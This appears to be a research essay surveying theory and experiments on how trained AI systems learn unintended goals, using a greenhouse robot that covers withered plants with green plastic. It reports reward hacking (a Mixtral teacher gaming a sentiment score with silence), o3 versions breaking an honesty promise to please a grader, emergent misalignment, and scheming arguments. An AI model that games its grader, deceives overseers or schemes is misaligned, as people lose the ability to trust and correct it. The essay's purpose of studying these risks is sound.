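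*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot can stay close to an imitator of a person without staying close to the person. Suppose the gardener never lays plastic, but the imitator can't rule this out and gives laying plastic a probability of one in a million. The divergence of a robot that always lays plastic is then only about 20 bits from the imitator but infinite from the gardener.

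Their main theorem concerns an imitator that uses the universal prior. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the first hailstorm.

1. For every model of the gardener, there is another that behaves the same until E and then does whatever earns the most reward.
2. The second model's program is only D bits longer. Those bits describe E, the reward function, a search for good actions and a number that says how much reward is enough.
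3. Until E happens, both models predict the same behaviour, so no amount of past data changes the ratio between their weights.
4. After E, the imitator therefore still gives at least about 2^(−D) of its belief to a gardener who starts pursuing reward. A robot can follow that policy for the rest of its existence at a total cost of about D bits.

Suppose D is 100 bits (an invented figure) and the designers allow a divergence of 0.01 bits per action. A robot that acts once a minute accumulates an allowance of 100 bits in about a week. When the first hailstorm comes, it can switch to pressing the key, although no gardener ever did.

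As training data grows, the set of simple events that have never happened shrinks, but very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows extremely slowly, at the same rate as the complexity of the simplest date simulators could still choose.

They also looked for this effect in a real language model, Mixtral, which is much weaker than current ones. One copy played a teacher and another a student. A smaller model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the teacher's reward. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (about 14 or 29 bits).

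With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the scoring model rated as neutral, worth half a point each time. Short turns also left room for more replies. Switching to silence used up much of the budget at the start, but staying silent afterwards cost very little. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations:

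| Comparison | First one judged better | First one judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the original model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the original model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Ten nats correspond to odds of about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The agent had therefore probably moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggested. The experiment supports the claim that a trained agent can exploit an imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. It doesn't show that the best way to earn reward is generally simple, which must also be true for the theorem to explain failures in practice.

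Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The robot would stay close to the cautious imitator, which asks for help, instead of an ordinary Bayesian one. As long as the true model is among its top models, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the gardener does. A robot within 10 bits of the cautious imitator is therefore also within 10 bits of the gardener. Laying plastic would put the robot infinitely many bits away from the cautious imitator, which gives that action a probability of zero.

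Nobody knows how to build a good approximation of this imitator for large models. A group of separately trained networks might stand in for the top models, but the group may leave out an important possibility, so Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

### What caution costs the greenhouse

A cautious robot needs someone available to answer its questions. Under the theorem on imitation, these can become rarer without ever stopping. Suppose the robot asks at its t-th decision with probability q = t^(−0.4), which keeps the sum of q³ finite. At 100 decisions a day, it asks roughly 104 questions in the first ten days and 6,600 in the first 27 years. That is a modest burden for a gardener who works there anyway, but a heavy one if the robot was supposed to run the greenhouse alone. If it asks while a pump is flooding a bed, it also needs an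 answer within minutes and a safe way to wait.

The robot gives up good ideas along with bad ones. With a budget of 10 bits, it can reliably do one thing that the gardener does one time in a thousand. If the gardener has never used drip irrigation and never would, the robot can't use it either, however much it would help the tomatoes. The designers could add drip irrigation by demonstrating it, but they would have to think of it themselves. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to allow decently superhuman performance without catastrophe, but they have no plan for getting the best possible performance safely.

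Finally, asking provides only the labels the gardener can give. If the robot shows a withered bed under green plastic to a gardener who doesn't notice the plastic, the gardener will confidently answer 1. The robot then discards the intended reward as inconsistent with that answer, and it has no reason to ask about that kind of bed again.

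## Do trained neural networks extrapolate goals by simplicity?

To train a robot, developers build a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. They change these numbers step by step until the network's outputs match the labels or earn a high reward. They don't list programs or measure their description lengths. Ebtekar and colleagues nevertheless think that frontier systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, and Google DeepMind researchers have trained small networks to imitate it. There is good experimental evidence that ordinary training favours simple functions, but it is much less clear whether it also favours simple goals.

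### Random parameters and simple functions

In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied networks before any training. They gave a network random parameters many times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function f was at most about

2^(−a × K(f) + b),

where a and b are constants and K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity. This resembles the weighting in the universal prior. It is only an upper limit, so complex functions are always rare, but a simple function can be rare too.

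*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this bias explains why networks predict well on new cases. The preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), describes an experiment with functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. Seven inputs allow 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 bits, and there are about 3 × 10^38 such functions. Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, the researchers measured complexity using a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a list by finding repeated patterns. A list of 128 zeros scores low, while the results of 128 coin tosses usually score high.

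To vary the strength of the bias toward simple functions, they drew the parameters of a ten-layer network from bell curves of different widths. A wider curve weakened the bias without removing it. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions agree with any 64 labels, and picking one of these at random does no better than guessing on the other 64 cases. On simple target functions, the network with the strongest bias did far better than guessing and significantly better than the network with the weakest bias. Both did badly on very complex targets.

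Even the weakest bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This was still too little, because each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If each extra bit also halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues measured nearly this balance in the strongly biased network. If each extra bit instead lowered a function's probability by only 40% (an invented figure), the total probability at each level of complexity would grow by a factor of 1.2 per bit, and functions with 80 more bits would together be about two million times as probable.

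Training seems to preserve this bias. Training by small steps finds each function with roughly the same probability as drawing random parameters until a set fits the labels. In the strongly biased network, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target. The designers in the greenhouse worry about this kind of error, although the experiment involved no goals.

The experiment can't determine whether a greenhouse robot would learn "the plants are healthy" or "the camera shows green". If the robot received these two facts as ready-made inputs, each function would copy one input and ignore the other, so neither would be simpler. A real robot receives pixels, and a network can probably detect green from pixels with less computation than it needs to detect health. The format of the inputs and the design of the network therefore help determine which function is simpler,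 as the choice of description language does.

### Simplicity as room among the parameters

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures simplicity differently. Its "learning coefficient" describes how precisely the data determine a network's parameters. The parameters start with a prior spread over some region. After n observations, the data typically determine each parameter that matters to within about 1/√n, so the share of the region that still fits the data shrinks by a factor of √n for each such parameter. With d parameters that all matter separately, the share is about n^(−d/2), and the learning coefficient is d/2. The coefficient is lower if many parameters can change together without affecting the output.

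Under the universal prior, labels that fit two rewards equally well never change the odds between them, but under this measure they can. Suppose two regions of parameter space fit all the labels equally well, one corresponding to "camera shows green" and the other to "plants are healthy", and the camera region's coefficient is lower by one. The odds in favour of the camera region then grow roughly in proportion to the number of labels, so a million labels change them by a factor of about a million, or 20 bits. Collecting more of the usual labels could therefore strengthen a network's preference for the wrong reward. This calculation assumes Bayesian learning from independent observations, which real training only approximates.

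Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, relate the two measures by constructing a single program that imitates such a Bayesian learner:

1. Start with the whole space of possible parameters.
2. Before generating each observation, divide the current region into smaller cubes as needed and choose one at random, in proportion to its prior probability.
3. Use the centre of that cube as the parameters and generate the next observation from them.
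4. Repeat forever, making the cubes smaller quickly enough that the error in the log probability at step t is at most 1/t².

These errors add up to at most π²/6 over an endless sequence. The program's probability for any data therefore stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian learner's. Since it is one of the programs in the universal prior M, the prior's total loss satisfies

−ln M(data) ≤ n × L + λ × ln n − (m − 1) × ln ln n + a bounded term,

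where L is the average loss of the best parameters on the data, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number that makes a small correction. The description of the model adds a fixed cost that doesn't grow with the data.

This connects the learning coefficient to Solomonoff's theory, but only as part of an upper bound. The universal prior may contain a much shorter explanation that no setting of the network's parameters can express. The theorem doesn't imply that functions with a low learning coefficient have short programs, or that functions with short programs have a low learning coefficient.

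*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to agents that learn from reward. It predicts that training begins with simple policies that lose a lot of reward and moves to complex policies that lose less. In a small grid world, the lost reward fell in sudden steps while the learning coefficient rose. This suggests how a simple wrong goal could survive training. A robot that has learned to value green pictures will move on to a more complicated goal only if that goal earns more reward in training, and the new goal won't earn more if the pictures always match the plants.

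### From functions to goals

The standard example of a network learning the wrong goal is CoinRun, the video game on which Armstrong and colleagues later tested concept extrapolation. Langosco and colleagues reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level often ran past it when it was elsewhere. The agents were still skilled at jumping over obstacles, so they were using their abilities for a different goal. Placing the coin randomly in a small percentage of the training levels made the error much less common.

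"Go right" may well be simpler for a network than "find the coin", because running right doesn't require recognising a small object. But the experiment didn't measure the complexity of either goal, so it shows that a network can learn the wrong goal, but not that simplicity is the reason.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as if colour were a simpler goal than shape. A follow-up study, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), suggests that chance also affects this preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than a thousand agents in a simplified version of the task. The agents learned to detect the object through one colour channel of the image, and which channel they used was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could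 change an agent's preference, whereas a procedure that always chose the shortest reward function would give the same answer every time.

Designers can also use simplicity as a warning. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so one that appears to work probably relies on a shortcut. It uses a small, weak network to detect these shortcuts. If the weak network can predict the labels, the training data probably contain a shortcut, and the designers can give less importance to the examples it solves. In the greenhouse, a weak network that counts green pixels would predict every label correctly. This would alert the designers to the shortcut, but giving all those labels less importance would leave nothing from which to learn about health, so they would still need a label for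 a muddy lens.

### Narrow and general dispositions

Language models provide a better test of whether a general goal is easier to learn than a narrow one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. The examples fitted at least two dispositions, "write insecure code" and "be harmful", and the model had partly learned the broader one.

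Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that a model can learn to be harmful in one area only, for example by giving bad medical advice while answering other questions normally. To get this result, they had to penalise changes to the model's behaviour in other areas. A general disposition to be harmful fitted the training data better than the narrow one for a given amount of parameter change, and random disturbances to the parameters damaged it less.

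This makes sense in terms of description length. "Be harmful" is shorter than "be harmful, but only about medicine", just as a reward with an exception for windy days is longer than one without it. But "be harmful" is short only for a model that already has a concept of harm, which a language model learns from human text before anyone trains it on medical advice. Its earlier training has therefore given it something like a description language with built-in instructions for certain goals. The designers of a greenhouse robot based on such a model wouldn't know which goals those are.

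The same preference for general dispositions doesn't by itself favour harmful ones. It could help if the model generalised from examples of good behaviour to a broad disposition to behave well.

### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

The most important general goal for reward extrapolation is "do whatever the grader rewards", where the grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. This goal is the language-model version of the reward that describes the labelling process. A model with this goal behaves exactly like one with the intended goal as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

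Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. They make two copies of a model and train each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader might reward honesty while the company's leadership wants the task finished. The other set reverses these preferences. They then give both copies the same task and compare the copies' behavior. In the greenhouse, one copy of the robot would read that its grader rewards healthy plants, and the other that it rewards green pictures. If only the second copy laid plastic, the robot would be following its grader.

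Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would work less well. A model might not believe an implausible claim it had just read, or might recognise a test and behave accordingly. When Højmark and colleagues tried such prompts, some models reasoned that the stated preference was a trap.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

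| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They found a similar trend when they averaged over 14 coding tests, in which the documents described style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model sided more often with the grader against users or developers. Its choices changed comparatively little when the disagreement was between two authorities other than the grader. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

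In a separate experiment, they compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests for reward. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. Training the model to exploit one kind of grader apparently made it more sensitive to graders in general.

This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader can cause a model's behaviour, but it doesn't establish why the model cares about the grader. A model might value reward for its own sake, or might want a high score so that training leaves some other goal unchanged, and the method counts both as reward-seeking. The documents themselves also affect behaviour, because both sets made honesty more prominent. In the early version of o3, both sets reduced the rate of broken promises well below its level before the model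 read any documents.

The increase may not occur in every training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and found no such increase. Differences in the amount or variety of training might explain this, but one failed replication on a different model isn't enough to tell which difference mattered.

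### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The forum article *Physics of RL* offers an explanation that doesn't rely on program lengths. It says a model can attempt a task either by thinking about what the grader wants and trying to provide it, or by using a task-specific skill without considering the grader. Training strengthens whichever approach earns more reward, and each approach improves faster the more the model uses it.

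With a single task, reward-seeking can win if it works better from the start or improves quickly enough to catch up. With many tasks, what the model learns in one can carry over to another. If a robot trains on a hundred different jobs, it improves a trick for pruning tomatoes mainly when it prunes tomatoes, but it practices working out how the job will be scored on all hundred. In the article's simulations, reward-seeking could therefore win even if it was very rare at the start, provided there were enough different tasks, and the rarer it was, the more tasks this took.

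The result depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and carrying over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The article also assumes, unrealistically by its own account, that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't make reward-seeking more effective. One commenter wanted the model to include the effort of thinking about the grader, because if the robot needs to know how to prune anyway, thinking about the score may add work without adding reward. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic helps with many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. So varied training favours general abilities of many kinds, most of which the designers want.

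Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of reasoning into a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. The paper includes tests on real models. Measuring these pressures would let researchers test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

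Variety helped in CoinRun, where a few levels with the coin in a new place taught the agents not to rely on running right. But the same variety may also favour reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the score depends on in each new level. Adding tasks removes goals that fit only some of them, but it leaves "do whatever the grader rewards", which fits them all.

The goal a network learns also depends on the starting model. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the research group Geodesic illustrates a rich-get-richer effect, in which behaviours that are common at the start get more practice and become more common still. In a language model, how common a behaviour is at the start depends largely on the text the model learned from. Training may therefore favour a goal that appears often in that text over a rarer one with a shorter description.

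A general goal may also take a lot of computation to use. A single pass through a network has a fixed number of steps, so a short program that searches for a long time may not fit, while a large collection of stored habits does. In this respect a network resembles a speed prior more than the universal prior. Models that reason at length before they answer can use more steps, which weakens the comparison.

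### The dispute over counting arguments

Before these experiments, much of the debate about unintended goals relied on counting possible goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether an AI system might behave well in training to gain power later. Many long-term goals would give a system this reason to behave well, while comparatively few goals match what its designers intended. Training therefore seems more likely to produce one of the unintended goals, unless something about it favours the intended ones. Carlsmith used a cautious version of this argument and estimated a roughly 25% chance of such scheming if developers used ordinary training methods to build sufficiently capable systems with goals.

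Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that networks never generalise, because far more functions fit the training labels and fail on new cases than fit the labels and succeed. The experiment with 128-bit functions contradicts that prediction. Of the functions that fit 64 labels, only about one in 220 billion gets at least 58 of the other 64 cases right, yet networks with a strong simplicity bias generalise well when the target is simple.

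The usual answer, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave to Belrose and Pope, is to count parameter settings or programs instead of functions. Functions that memorise the labels and behave randomly elsewhere have long descriptions, so they get little weight in such a count. This answers the objection, but the argument then depends on how much of the parameter space leads to each goal, not just on how many goals would motivate scheming. Nobody has measured how much of the parameter space leads to each goal in a large model.

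Carlsmith also considered a more direct argument from simplicity. Since many goals would motivate scheming, training could produce whichever is easiest to represent, while an honest system needs one particular goal. But Carlsmith thought the difference in simplicity might be small, because a capable model already has concepts for what its designers want and needs only a few more bits to point to them. Belrose and Pope went further and doubted that a network stores its goal in a separate place where a shorter goal would take up less space.

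Belrose and Pope are right that counting the possible goals doesn't predict which one training will produce. But their objection doesn't show that training will produce the intended goal, because both the intended goal and "do whatever the grader rewards" can predict new cases correctly. The results for o3 support the concern about reward-seeking, but they don't show whether the model has hidden long-term plans. They also show that the outcome changed during a single training run, which a fixed count of goals can't explain.

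### What a language model could have in place of simulators

The argument that the universal prior is malign depends on programs that simulate whole worlds, and no existing language model contains anything like them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar danger with a more ordinary cause. It treats a language model as a text predictor, which has to infer what kind of author wrote the beginning of a document in order to predict how it continues. That author may be another AI system.

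Suppose someone gives a model the opening of a greenhouse manual that is much better than any existing one and asks it to continue. Suppose machines write 10% of all such manuals, and one in ten machine-written manuals is this good, compared with one in a thousand written by people (all invented figures). An accurate predictor would then assign about 92% probability to a machine having written the opening, even though the prompt never mentions machines. If it also assigns some probability to that machine having harmful goals, it may continue the manual as such a machine would.

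Users can influence this inference only through text. They can add a line saying that a person wrote the manual, but the model may treat that line as something a machine could also have written. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to predicting what a camera will show, where one can ask for futures in which the camera shows a diamond but not for futures in which the diamond is really there. They propose choosing prompts so that the most likely author is a trustworthy person.

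They also argue in favour of simplicity. Because "predict the data" is a very simple objective, they think training is more likely to produce a model that really pursues it than one that pursues a complicated goal. They were unsure whether this still applies to a model after reinforcement learning on people's judgements, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2023.

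The harmful author in this argument doesn't need to know that the predictor exists or want to influence it. The model imitates the author because the text makes that author likely, not because this saves bits on an output rule. Designers can therefore reduce the danger by changing the training text or the prompt, but these changes would not remove simulated civilisations from the universal prior. Even a weak predictor may imitate a harmful author.

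Later work on narrow training gives some support to the idea that models infer an author from examples. Betley and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The model didn't become broadly harmful. The new requests made the code look like the work of a helpful teacher rather than a malicious assistant.

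*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports a pattern of internal activity in models that had become harmful in this way. The pattern also appeared strongly when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a model's answers more harmful, and weakening it made them less so. These experiments suggest that a model can learn a goal by recognising a kind of character it has met in text, which no measure of a reward function's length takes into account. If the greenhouse robot used such a model and its labels rewarded green plastic over withered plants, it might learn both to prefer green and to act like someone who deceives the gardener. The experiments don't show a model predicting a powerful AI system from the future.
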